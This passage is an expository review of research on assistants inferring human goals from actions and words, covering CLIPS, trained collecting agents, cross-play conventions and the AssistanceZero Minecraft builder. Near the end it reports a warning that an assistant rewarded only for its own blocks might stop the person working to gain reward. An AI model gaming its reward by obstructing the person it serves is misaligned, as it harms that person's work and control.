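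In one of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's examples, the prior probability that the person wants A is 1%. Their pragmatic robot can become nearly certain of A after one move, which is impressive if the person is signalling. But if people are literal, about 98% of those who put their block at the side want L.

The pedagogic model was the better fit for 70% of Milli and Dragan's teachers. If the same share of builders signalled perfectly, the pragmatic robot would do better for priors above about 0.13 and worse for lower ones. This is only a rough guide, because those teachers had been told to teach.

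The comparison so far assumes that the robot's prior is right. If the designer sets it to 0.2 but half of the people actually want A, the literal robot still builds L every time and averages 1.0. The pragmatic robot averages 1.5 even if nobody signals, because its response doesn't depend on the prior. This is the best argument for Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's position. The pragmatic robot is safer if the designer may be badly wrong about what people want, although the literal robot is safer if the uncertainty is about whether they signal.

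In the block task, the pragmatic robot puts its block at the side in both cases, finishing A after the human's side move and L after her top move. A machine that always put its block at the side, without observing or modelling the human, would score the same. The human is in control because the robot's move is predictable and hers decides the shape. The example clearly shows how a literal robot can take that control away, but it doesn't show pragmatic inference producing behaviour that a much simpler rule could not. Showing that would require a task in which the robot's best move differs between the goals.

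The simple rule has an advantage for the person. If the robot spoils her L once, she can probably work out that she should put her next block on top. But if they each have only one block, she can't repair the first mistake.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac validated their method by computing the robots' beliefs in this task for different priors and levels of rationality. They didn't test the robot with people, so it is unknown how often people would put a block on top to signal L. The closest human evidence is probably Kumar and Steyvers's block-moving game, in which principals' useful first moves tended to fit fewer goals than chance would predict. This tendency falls short of the complete separation that the theorem requires. Even in their illustrative model of a principal who signals, one informative move was only 1.4 times as likely as a less informative one, at a noise level Kumar and Steyvers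 chose for the demonstration.

A designer could avoid choosing between the two robots by estimating what share of people signal, much as Mayn and colleagues' listener weighs two kinds of speaker. If the estimate is q, the belief after a side move becomes:

P(A | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − q)/2)

With b at 0.2, this belief exceeds one half when q does, so the robot would switch to building A exactly when that raises the average score. But whenever it estimated that fewer than half of people signal, it would go back to building L, and someone who wanted A would again have no move that would get the robot to build it.

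## A helper that combines instructions with observed actions

In the block task, the human can communicate only through where she puts her one block. People who work together usually talk as well, but they leave a lot out. "Can you hold that door?" is clear enough to someone who can see which door the speaker is walking towards. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), a helper that interprets such requests by combining the words with what the speaker is doing.

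### One plan for two partners

CLIPS contains a model of the person who gives the instruction. For each goal she might have, the model works out a joint plan, which covers her own actions and the ones she expects from the helper. She carries out her part, choosing actions by the Boltzmann rule, and from time to time she voices a piece of the plan. The model produces her sentence in three steps:

- It runs the plan forward and keeps only the actions worth mentioning, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door.
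- It picks a few of these at random, up to three or four, to form a command in a formal notation.
- A language model turns the command into everyday English.

To interpret a real instruction, the helper runs this process in reverse, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | plan for the goal) × P(words | plan for the goal)

The language model is needed only for the last term and does not infer the person's goal. Its input is a command, such as one for the robot to hand over a blue key, and 12 or 18 examples of commands paired with sentences. It estimates how probable the person's actual sentence is as a wording of that command. The helper adds up these probabilities over all the commands that the plan could have produced.

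The helper has to leave its own actions out of the calculation. Suppose it has stood still so far. A joint plan that gives the helper nothing to do would explain this very well, so if the helper counted its own inaction as evidence, it would conclude that the person didn't need help.

CLIPS estimates the probability of each goal, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that are still plausible. In one problem, a person asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two. Opening one of them is the quickest way to the gem she probably wants, but would put another plausible gem out of reach. CLIPS opens the other door, which leads to both gems. A version that picked one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and pursued it opened the riskier door 66% of the time.

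### Forks and knives

Another of the problems is set in VirtualHome, a simulated household. A person puts three plates on the dinner table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She has one of 12 possible goals. She is laying one to four places, and every place gets the same setting, which is a plate alone, a plate with a fork and knife, or a plate with a fork, knife and bowl.

Her words rule out the goals without cutlery, and the plurals suggest more than one place. That leaves six goals, with two, three or four places and with or without bowls. Her actions alone also leave six goals. Nobody who wanted one or two places would put out three plates, so she must want three or four, with any of the three combinations of items. Only four goals fit both her words and her actions.

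The words also help to choose among those four. To simplify the calculation, suppose the four are equally likely after the plates and that she names two kinds of item at random from those still missing.

| Goal | Kinds of item still missing | Chance of naming forks and knives | Belief after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three places, no bowls | Forks, knives | 1 | 55% |
| Four places, no bowls | Plates, forks, knives | 1/3 | 18% |
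| Three places with bowls | Forks, knives, bowls | 1/3 | 18% |
| Four places with bowls | Plates, forks, knives, bowls | 1/6 | 9% |

The helper is now 73% sure that she is laying three places. It can start work before it is certain, because all four goals require at least three forks and three knives.

### How well it worked

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 25 problems for VirtualHome and 30 for a grid game called Doors, Keys & Gems. In the grid game, the person wants one of four coloured gems, most of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The robot can fetch keys and unlock doors, but it can't pick up gems.

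The researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only the instruction or only the actions, and with a literal helper that ignored the person's actions and carried out the request in the most efficient way it could find. In the grid game, they gave the same task to GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could interpret images, and to 100 people, who each judged 15 problems. The table shows the average probability given to the true goal, the share of the right keys and doors chosen, and the length of the resulting plans relative to those of CLIPS.

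| Helper | True goal, grid game | Right keys and doors | Plan length, grid game | True goal, VirtualHome | Plan length, VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% | 1.00 | 63% | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 55% | 83% | 1.26 | 37% | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 31% | 40% | 1.68 | 25% | 1.30 |
| Literal | – | 54% | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 37% | – | – | – |
| People | 67% | 85% | – | – | – |

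No helper could identify the goal with 100% accuracy, because some problems leave several gems equally plausible. CLIPS did better than the average person at choosing the right help. Its judgements correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for the goals and 0.96 for the help, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for the typical participant's ratings.

The literal helper often failed because people ask for only part of what they need. In one problem, the person asks for a red key, but two red doors block her way to the red gem. CLIPS fetches two red keys, while the literal helper brings one.

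GPT-4V did little better than random guessing among four gems, but this reflects its poor vision more than its reasoning. It invented labels for objects and overlooked which doors blocked which gems. It did infer that a person who asks for a key probably wants something behind a door of the same colour as the key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested that such a model might do much better with a symbolic description of the layout.

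The table also makes the words look more necessary to a helper than they are, because each helper in it stopped learning right after the instruction. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let the helpers keep updating their beliefs as the person moved, the one that used only actions chose 90% of the right keys and doors instead of 40%. Its plans were 15% longer than those of the original CLIPS in the grid game and only 3% longer in VirtualHome. CLIPS itself took 12% longer in VirtualHome when it kept updating, because in one problem the robot and the simulated person got stuck reacting to each other. Without that problem, it would have done slightly better than before.

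The 2023 study by Ying and colleagues, which CLIPS builds on, found the same pattern in people. Participants watched a person and a robot collect a gem together and judged which gem the team was after. In one scene, the person says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" She could reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is closer to a red door, so both people and the model immediately favoured the yellow and blue gems. Across 20 scenes, participants who knew the instruction initially gave the true goal an average probability of 51%, compared with 23% for those who didn't. By the end, the averages were 94% and 92%. An instruction mostly lets an observer identify the goal sooner, which is useful to a helper that has to decide early which key to fetch.

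### What the shared plan leaves out

CLIPS treats the two partners as one agent, so the helper only has to work out which joint plan the person is following. This avoids the circular, nested reasoning of the full equilibrium. Ying and colleagues acknowledged that the model is odd, because the person has no reason to announce a plan that both partners already share, but they defended it as a useful approximation.

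With this approximation, CLIPS assumes, like the literal robot in the soup-or-salad kitchen, that the person acts as if the helper already knew her goal. If she waited instead of adding spinach, CLIPS would presumably learn as little as that robot did, unless she also said something. But it wouldn't make the mistake a pragmatic robot can make, of treating an ordinary action as a signal.

CLIPS also simplifies how people choose their words by assuming that a speaker mentions a random selection of the important actions in her plan. In the example with the plates, the helper favoured three places without bowls only because the person had nothing else left to mention. As in Franke and Degen's easier puzzles, this conclusion doesn't require a speaker who is trying to be informative. In the terms used here, the helper mostly performs plain goal inference on two kinds of evidence, although Zhi-Xuan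 and colleagues call it pragmatic. Ying and colleagues suggested that a more thoughtful speaker would consider which plans the listener might expect and mention the actions that distinguish her plan from those.

Words avoid the two-button problem. Partners who speak the same language can ask for a blue key without needing a private convention.

The experiments leave some doubt about how well CLIPS would work with real users. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, basing them on how people had communicated in earlier exploratory studies, and chose by hand which actions were worth mentioning. The simulated person also followed a joint plan much like the one CLIPS assumed. In the one grid problem where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal, the person had taken an inefficient route, and the robot confidently did the wrong thing. CLIPS also checks every possible goal and command one by one,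 which would take too long if there were many more of them, and it can't ask a question when it is unsure.

### Learning what someone will want next time

CLIPS infers a goal for the current task. Two earlier studies, from 2022, examined what an instruction reveals about the speaker's preferences in later tasks.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who tells a booking agent, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." Suppose this flight is also the most expensive. An agent that considered only her choice might conclude that she likes both JetBlue and high prices. But she named the airline when she could have said "the expensive flight", so the airline probably matters to her, and she may still prefer cheap flights when everything else is equal.

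Their model combines two reasons for choosing words:

P(words | preferences) = α × P(words, if she only wants the right flight now) + (1 − α) × P(words, if she is describing her preferences)

The weight α sets how much she cares about the current booking compared with later ones. To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired up online workers to play a booking game. One player had secret preferences over features such as airline, price and number of stops, and described the flight they wanted. In each new round, the other could ask for a description or earn more points by choosing correctly without one. The workers wrote 2,568 messages in 813 games. The model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated the words only as a way to pick out a flight. The researchers tested it on the 91 highest-scoring games, so it might do worse with people who explain themselves badly.

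How much a speaker should describe depends on how long the listener will be on its own. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, studied this with a game about picking mushrooms. A guide can either give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue is worth −2". If the listener will visit H patches of mushrooms and the guide can see only the first, the value of a message is:

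(1/H) × reward in the visible patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in an unknown patch

An instruction to pick a particular mushroom works very well in the visible patch but is useless wherever that mushroom doesn't grow, while a description applies everywhere. In simulations, instructions were therefore better when the guide supervised every choice, and descriptions were better when the listener had to act alone for longer.

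People made the same switch in an experiment where 99 participants each advised 28 tourists. Most messages were instructions when the tourist was visiting only one patch and descriptions when the tourist was going on to others. But participants didn't follow the model completely, because they often preferred a true description even when an exaggerated one could lead the listener to better choices.

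Sumers and colleagues then gave all 2,772 messages to several simulated listeners and measured the average reward each would earn in future patches.

| Listener | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the message literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes the guide considered one patch | 0.83 |
| Assumes the guide considered four patches | 0.91 |
| Knows the true number of patches | 0.93 |
| Infers the number from the message | 0.94 |

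Pragmatic inference helped here with messages from real people, whereas Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot gained nothing from real teachers. This is partly because the literal listener here is a weaker baseline. It learns nothing about other mushrooms from an instruction like "take the spotted red one", and most of the improvement came from such instructions. Milli and Dragan's literal robot already inferred a reward function from what people did. The listener that assumed a single patch is probably a closer match for that robot, because it infers preferences but assumes the guide cared only about the choice at hand. Even that listener earned clearly less than the one that inferred how far ahead the guide was thinking.

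That listener also gives a robot a practical way to tell which kind of human it is dealing with. It doesn't have to assume that a speaker is teaching for the long term, because a description suggests that she is and an instruction suggests that she isn't. A side move in the block task doesn't indicate whether the human is teaching for the long term.

### Language models on their own

All three systems expressed the reasoning in equations and used language models only as components, if at all. More recently, researchers have tested whether a language model can interpret an ambiguous request without such equations.

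In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) adapted 16 of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' grids and described them in text, so the models didn't need to interpret a picture. They wrote 20 scenarios, 12 with an incomplete or ambiguous instruction, and compared three models with 52 students. The table shows how often each model and the students inferred the person's goal.

| | Two worked scenarios | Seven worked examples and extra rules |
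|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | – |

With enough guidance, the two larger models did about as well as people. The guidance was quite specific, since it included extra rules to work out which gem the person wanted from her movements, her instruction and the grid. There were only 20 scenarios, so each one accounts for five percentage points of a model's score.

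In the scenario students found hardest, the person walks towards a blue key and says, "Can you go get the red key?" There are two red keys, one locked behind a blue door. She is evidently fetching the blue key for a later door, so the robot should bring the red key it can reach now. Only 56% of students understood what she was trying to do, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 got it right when given the seven examples.

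Models did much worse on HandMeThat, a set of household scenes in which a person does several things and then asks a robot for an object. The text lists every object and its properties, so the model lacks only the person's goal. In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 on 400 of these scenes, with one attempt at each and no chance to ask questions. They prompted it to infer the person's goal before choosing its actions. GPT-5 found the right object 81% of the time when the literal meaning of the request was clear. It succeeded only 18% of the time when it had to infer the goal from the person's earlier actions, and 8% when it also had to consider why the person had worded the request that way.

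Hosseynzadeh and colleagues also tried adding a written description and a generated picture of each step, but this made no significant difference. This isn't surprising, because both came from the same text and so contained no new evidence about the goal.

It is unclear why GPT-5 did so badly here when older models matched people on the grids. The grids had at most a few gems to choose from, and some of the instructions were clear, whereas a household has many more objects. GPT-5 also saw only two solved examples, which the researchers picked at random. A good score on a small puzzle doesn't show that a model can combine actions and words in a more crowded setting. Newer models may do better than GPT-5, which dates from 2025.

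A helper can ask for clarification when a request remains ambiguous. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask when they should. A speaker tells the model to stack some blocks and sometimes omits a colour or a number. If she asks for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" next to them, the natural guess is that those should be blue too. The context is what the model has just built, so the test doesn't involve inferring anything from the speaker's actions.

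Two speakers each gave 12 incomplete instructions. One left out a detail only when the natural guess was correct, while for the other the natural guess was correct only four times out of 12. After each attempt, the model learned what the speaker had wanted, so it could infer which speaker was reliable.

A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. Asking a question lost 5 points but always got a truthful answer, so asking before building earned a net 5 points with either speaker. Guessing earned 10 points with the reliable speaker but lost 3.3 on average with the unreliable one. Once a model had estimated each speaker's reliability, its best strategy was to ask the unreliable speaker about every incomplete instruction and never ask the reliable one.

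| Model | Questions to the reliable speaker | Questions to the unreliable speaker | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89% |

None of the three models adjusted its questions much to the speaker. In a version of the task without questions, all three made the natural guess between 89% and 98% of the time with the reliable speaker. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. GPT-5.1 lowered its ratings for the unreliable speaker the most, by 0.6 points on average, but it never asked her what she meant in the version that allowed questions.

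## Two agents trained together on a collecting task

The assistant in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) began as an untrained neural network and learned through reinforcement learning while practising with a partner. It had neither the designer-written equations that the robots described so far used to interpret people nor the language models' training on human text.

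The partner is a second network, the principal, which stands in for the human. The two move around a five-by-five grid that holds ten objects of two kinds, say circles and triangles. In each episode, only one kind is correct. When either agent enters a cell with an object, the object disappears, and both agents receive +1 if it was the correct kind and −1 otherwise. An episode lasts ten steps, and in each step each agent moves one cell or stays put.

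Only the principal's input includes which kind of object counts. The agents can't send messages, so the assistant has to infer the goal from what it sees the principal do. It also can't learn the goal by trial and error within an episode, because Woodward and colleagues withheld rewards until the episode ended. This is an assistance game, except that the assistant doesn't observe the principal's actions directly, only the changes they make to the grid.

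### Two speeds of learning

Each agent is a recurrent Q-network. At every step the network estimates, for each of the five possible actions, how much reward the pair will earn from then on, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. (During training it also tries a random action about one time in twenty.) After each batch of 100 episodes, the training program adjusts the networks to bring their estimates closer to this target:

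target = reward in this step + γ × highest estimate in the next step

γ discounts later rewards, as in the Bellman equation for the kitchen robot. Unlike that equation, this target doesn't include a belief about the goal.

A recurrent network passes a summary of its past inputs to its own next step, which gives it a memory. Learning therefore happens at two speeds. The weights, which determine how the network responds to its inputs, change slowly over 150,000 adjustments, or 15 million episodes, and stay fixed within an episode. The memory changes at every step, and Woodward and colleagues cleared it before each episode. Since the assistant can't carry over the last goal, it earns the most reward when its weights let it infer the current goal from the principal's behaviour and hold that goal in memory. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

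An assistant without memory sees only the current grid. If the principal has just picked up a circle, the grid no longer shows that the circle was there.

### When movement costs the principal

Woodward and colleagues ran the first experiment twice, once with no penalty for moving and once with a penalty of 0.4 points each time the principal moved. They tested the pairs from ten training runs on 100 layouts that the agents had not seen.

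| Assistant | Pair's score, free movement | Pair's score, with penalty | Assistant's part of the score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 4.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| With memory | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| None (principal alone) | 4.0 | 1.2 | – |

When movement is free, the principal can collect most of the right objects itself, so help adds little. Help matters more when there is a penalty for moving. The principal alone then earns 0.6 from an object one step away and 0.2 from one two steps away, and would lose 0.2 by fetching one from three steps away. With this penalty, an assistant that knows the goal raises the score by 2.8 points, and the assistant that had to infer the goal raised it by 2.4.

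The results for the assistant without memory are puzzling. With free movement it moved 80% of the time and never collected anything, but with the penalty it earned 1.3 points on average, though this varied a lot between training runs. Perhaps the principal's position partly made up for the missing memory. Both agents start in the centre, so a principal standing one cell to the left must have moved there, and the assistant can see evidence of that move for as long as the principal stays there.

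### A principal that stands still

In one test episode with the penalty, the assistant identified which kind of object to collect from a single move by the principal, and then collected all of them. In another, it identified the right kind from the principal not moving.

Suppose a circle is right next to the principal and the nearest triangle is further away. If circles counted, stepping onto the circle would earn the principal 0.6 points after the penalty and would also show the assistant what to collect. If triangles counted, the principal would do better to stay still and leave the collecting to the assistant. So when the principal stays still, that suggests triangles count. The pragmatic robot in ChefWorld drew the same kind of conclusion from a person who waited, but Fisac and colleagues had programmed that reasoning into the robot.

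The assistant would learn little here from plain goal inference. A principal that acted as if alone would hardly ever stand still. If five of the ten objects count and all ten lie at random, at least one of the five is within two steps about 98% of the time, and fetching it is usually worth the penalty. To an assistant that expected such a principal, standing still would look like a mistake under either goal, so it would be weak evidence at best. Stillness is informative mainly to an assistant that has got used to a principal that relies on it. In this respect, the trained pair behaves more like a pedagogic human with a pragmatic robot than like a literal human with a literal robot.

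### Following, asking and answering

In the second experiment, each agent could see only one cell in any direction, and all the objects lay along the edge of the grid. The assistant stayed with the principal until the principal did something that revealed the goal, then left to collect objects by itself. It scored 1.9 of the pair's 4.7 points. Watching the principal brought it no direct reward, so the assistant must have learned to watch because doing so led to later rewards.

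The third experiment took place in a small L-shaped space with a single object, and the principal lost 0.1 points for each move. In half of the episodes, the assistant could already see whether the object was worth collecting, so it was wasteful for the principal to volunteer that information.

The trained agents found a way round this. When the assistant didn't know whether an object was worth collecting, it moved into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it if it was worth collecting, or stayed put if it wasn't. The assistant then collected the object or left it accordingly. Woodward and colleagues describe this as a question and an answer. On average, the assistant earned 0.5 points per episode and the principal lost 0.1 on its moves.

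Unlike its moves in the first experiment, the principal's last step doesn't collect anything and serves only to inform the assistant. The opposite code, in which a step closer meant a bad object, would have worked just as well if good and bad objects were equally common. The code is therefore a convention, though perhaps not an entirely arbitrary one. A principal that was going to fetch the object itself would also step towards it, so a step closer probably meant "good" early in training, before the agents had developed any code.

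### People in the principal's place

In the last experiment, Woodward and colleagues replaced the shapes with lemons and plums, and gave the networks pictures of the scene instead of a description of each cell. Movement was free again. Training became unstable, partly because each network predicted rewards that depended on a partner that kept changing. With the original design, 75% of training runs collapsed. With a modified design in which the two networks shared an estimate of how well the pair was doing, 64% collapsed.

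Ten people unfamiliar with the research then took over from the principal. Each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 alone, after ten practice games of each kind. They were told that the assistant had to learn the right fruit from them. Their average score was 3.8 alone and 4.2 with the assistant. Assistants scored 4.6 with the principals they had trained with.

In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. Without those games, the average score was 4.7, not statistically different from that of the trained pairs, so the assistants evidently shared the work with people without trouble once they had the right goal. Judging from the averages, the games with the wrong fruit had a mean score of only about half a point, more than three points below what people scored alone. Woodward and colleagues attribute these errors to co-adaptation, meaning that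 the assistant had become too used to its training partner.

### Inference or convention

Q-learning rewards the assistant for acting on the best available estimate of the goal. For any particular principal, that estimate is the Bayesian posterior, with a likelihood determined by the principal's actual habits. A perfectly trained assistant would therefore behave as if it had calculated how probable the principal's move was under each goal, whatever the network actually computed. It might have learned something general about how agents with goals choose between objects, or it might have learned a long list of associations between its partner's movements and the objects that turned out to count. Woodward and colleagues did not examine the inside of the networks, and scores from pairs that trained together don't show which of these the assistant learned.

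A new partner makes a better test, and most of the games with people went well. But these games were an easy test because moving carried no penalty. People could just collect fruit, and someone who picks up a lemon presumably wants lemons. An assistant can learn that without a shared code and with hardly any thought about what else the person could have done. People also had little reason to stand still, so the games don't show whether the assistant would have understood a person who did.

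Some of the other behaviour looks more like convention. In the second experiment, the two agents tended to move in the same direction on the first step, and that direction varied between training runs. As with Fisac and colleagues' two buttons, any choice works if both partners make it. If a person went left while the assistant went right, they would end up two cells apart and unable to see each other.

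The question-and-answer routine also depended on timing. When an assistant that already knew the object was bad wandered into the principal's view late in an episode, the principal didn't respond. Woodward and colleagues treat this as a quirk of training that might disappear if the agents started at different points in the episode. It could also be a sensible inference, since an assistant that needed an answer would have come sooner.

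Woodward and colleagues thought that these habits would make agents from different training runs less compatible, but they gave no scores for such pairs. Pairing agents from separate runs later became a standard test called cross-play. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example with robots that have to avoid each other. Robots that train together settle at random on swerving either left or right, so robots from separate runs crash half the time when they meet.

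Agents can score much lower with partners they didn't train with. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) compare methods on Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. On one layout, agents that had trained with copies of themselves scored 172 with their own partners and 36 with partners from other training runs. On another layout, the scores were 194 and −30.

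Woodward and colleagues suggested training an assistant with a population of partners so that it couldn't depend on the habits of one. On Overcooked V2, a method of this kind never averaged more than 46 in cross-play on any of the six layouts. Chirra and colleagues did much better by having language models write the players as computer programs, which averaged between 120 and 218. The models could test each program only with copies of itself, although they were told to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. Practising with a copy therefore doesn't have to produce conventions that only the copies understand. But the models already had a lot of general knowledge, so their success is not evidence that reinforcement learning would find the same strategies from scratch.

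Fukushima and Puphal (2026) point out in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* that a lower cross-play score with a new partner shows that there was a convention, but not what it was or where the agents used it. They study Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and rely on hints. A program can use the literal content of the hints and the visible cards to calculate exactly how likely each play is to fail. If plays fail less often than this, and assuming a fair shuffle and no other source of information, the player's success must partly reflect something beyond the literal content.

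In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) found that pairs of people failed 26 percentage points less often than the calculation predicted. They also tested a series of trained agents. The first learned to interpret past actions only literally, and each later one could infer more from them. The difference between the predicted and actual failure rates grew steadily along the series, from 1.6 to 21.7 points.

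Even this measure can't distinguish inference from convention. Fukushima and colleagues note that a partner who simply hints at cards worth playing also makes plays more successful, whether or not the two players share a code. The principal's stillness could likewise reflect either inference or convention.

Fukushima and Puphal also forbade plays in situations where the agents had been doing much better than the literal prediction. When one such situation was blocked, the agents lost few points because they partly made up for it in others. When several were blocked at once, they lost 1.84 points, compared with 0.77 for the separate losses added together. A similar test on the collecting task could force the principal to make a meaningless first move and check whether the assistant still worked out the goal. If it did, it would have to be using more than the code of moving or staying.

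### What learning theory adds

The ten training runs show that two learners can reach a useful understanding, but not that they reliably will. Most of the runs with pictures collapsed. The guarantee of about 63% that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved for their repeated game applies instead to partners who learn separately. One round of that game is like a collecting episode in which each partner acts only once.

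They measure success by assistance regret:

assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of strategies) − (total reward the partners earned)

A fixed pair assigns one action to every preference and one response to every action, so the best fixed pair is the best code the partners could have used from the start. The partners' target is a fraction α of the reward that pair would have earned, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the best pair would have earned 800 points and the partners earned 600. If α is 1, their regret is 200. If α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, the target drops to 506 points and their regret is −94.

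Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' learning rules guarantee that any average shortfall per round from this lower target shrinks towards zero. Ignoring slowly growing factors, halving the guaranteed limit on the shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds, or only four times as many if the partners agree beforehand on how the human will announce a new code through her actions.

The odd fraction comes from having fewer signals than preferences. Suppose a human has two buttons that only send signals, and an assistant can cook three dishes. The human has six possible preferences, all equally likely. Dish A satisfies preferences 1, 2, 3 and 4, dish B satisfies 1, 3 and 5, and dish C satisfies 2, 4 and 6. With two signals, the assistant can use only two dishes. If the partners start with A because it satisfies the most preferences, a second dish adds only one more, for a total of five, whereas B and C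 together satisfy all six.

With three dishes, every pair is easy to check, but the number of combinations grows very quickly as dishes are added. Choosing the best combination is called the maximum coverage problem. Picking the dish that adds the most at each turn closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible total, where k is the number of signals. After k picks, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap is left, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate method that has the same guarantee.

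Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger fraction in the coverage problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any fast method to do it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that every coverage problem can be turned into an assistance game like the one with the dishes, so fast learning rules with a better guarantee would also solve coverage problems that seem intractable. This limit applies to the hardest games. The collecting task is much easier, with two goals and many ways to signal them, so the limit doesn't explain why the assistants got the goal wrong with people.

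The proof also shows that the assistant needs to understand very little. The human's learning rule computes a good pair of strategies from her past preferences, and she plays her half, changing it only rarely. Without being told its half, the assistant keeps a separate record for each action she can take and learns by trial and error which response to that action has been earning the most. Pairing a stable human with an adaptive assistant avoids much of the trouble that Woodward and colleagues had with two networks changing at once.

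An assistant of this kind does not model what else the human could have done, or even what preferences she might have. It learns only a convention, which is enough for the guarantee. But if someone uses a different convention, the assistant has to learn the new one from the rewards. Woodward and colleagues' assistant could not do this with the ten people, because its weights were fixed and it observed no rewards while it played.

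## A Minecraft assistant trained by reinforcement learning

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break cubic blocks. The assistant has to infer which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses a person is building, whereas Woodward and colleagues' assistant had to work out which of two kinds of object to collect. The paper lists "understanding pragmatic communication" among the behaviours that emerged from the training. If that is right, reinforcement learning can produce pragmatic inference in a task far too large for the calculations that designers wrote into the kitchen and block-building robots.

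The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. The assistant sees the same blocks but not the blueprint, and the two can't talk. They work in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding air or one of nine other kinds of block. At each step a player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing, which makes more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment. Supplies are unlimited, so the assistant can't help just by fetching materials.

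Both players receive the same reward:

reward = block changes needed before the step − block changes needed after it

Placing a correct block or breaking a wrong one earns a point, and undoing correct work loses one.

The houses come from an earlier study in which people built any house they liked, and Laidlaw and colleagues held some of them out for testing. The task is feasible because very few of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements would look like a house. Walls tend to be straight and roofs tend to cover the rooms, so the assistant can infer a lot about the rest of a house from a few blocks. It can also help before it knows the whole design, for example by digging out the foundation once the edges are clear, though it needs to know the exact design to add the last decorations.

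### Freezing the human

Laidlaw and colleagues first build a program that knows the blueprint and plays the person. How it chooses actions stays fixed while the assistant trains, so two networks never change at the same time. For the assistant, this simulated person is part of the environment, like the rules of the game. The assistant therefore faces a single-agent problem with one hidden fact, the blueprint. This is a POMDP, the kind of planning problem that the kitchen robot faced.

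The solution to this problem is the assistant's best response to that particular model of the human. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, whose theory lets both partners learn, note that AssistanceZero works well in practice but has not been proven to play optimally.

Fixing the human model also limits what the assistant can learn. If the simulated person is a literal human, the best possible assistant is a literal robot, however long it trains.

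### Why reward alone failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The assistant plays many games, and after each batch the training program slightly raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. Even with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier steps, the trained assistant built 0% of the house.

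A player that PPO trained with the blueprint in view finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42%, so building itself is not what makes the assistant's task hard. Laidlaw and colleagues think the assistant struggles because it has to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy score. The score is noisy because it also depends on the person's actions, and because even a sensible guess about a block is sometimes wrong. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant places or breaks are mistakes. This is the clearest pattern in the data, so the assistant learns to leave the blocks alone.

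Laidlaw and colleagues then made the task easier for PPO by removing the memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and adding a separate training signal for choosing the right kind of block. The best version built 7% of the house. They warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it might gain reward by stopping the person from working so that it can do the work itself.

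### Planning with a predicted house

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached a superhuman level at Go and chess by simulating possible continuations of a game. AlphaZero can do this because the rules determine what each move leads to and who has won. In the building game, what happens next also depends on the person, and the reward depends on a blueprint the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to fill the gaps. Given the history of the game so far, the network estimates:

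- how promising each of the assistant's own actions is
- how much reward the pair will earn from now on
- how likely each kind of block is in each cell of the finished house
- how likely each action is to be the person's next one

Before it acts, the assistant runs a tree search, which simulates possible futures one after another. It uses 100 simulations per action in training and 20 in tests. At each point in a simulated future, the search picks the assistant action a with the highest value of:

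Q(h, a) + c × P(a | h) × √(total tries at h) / (1 + tries of a)

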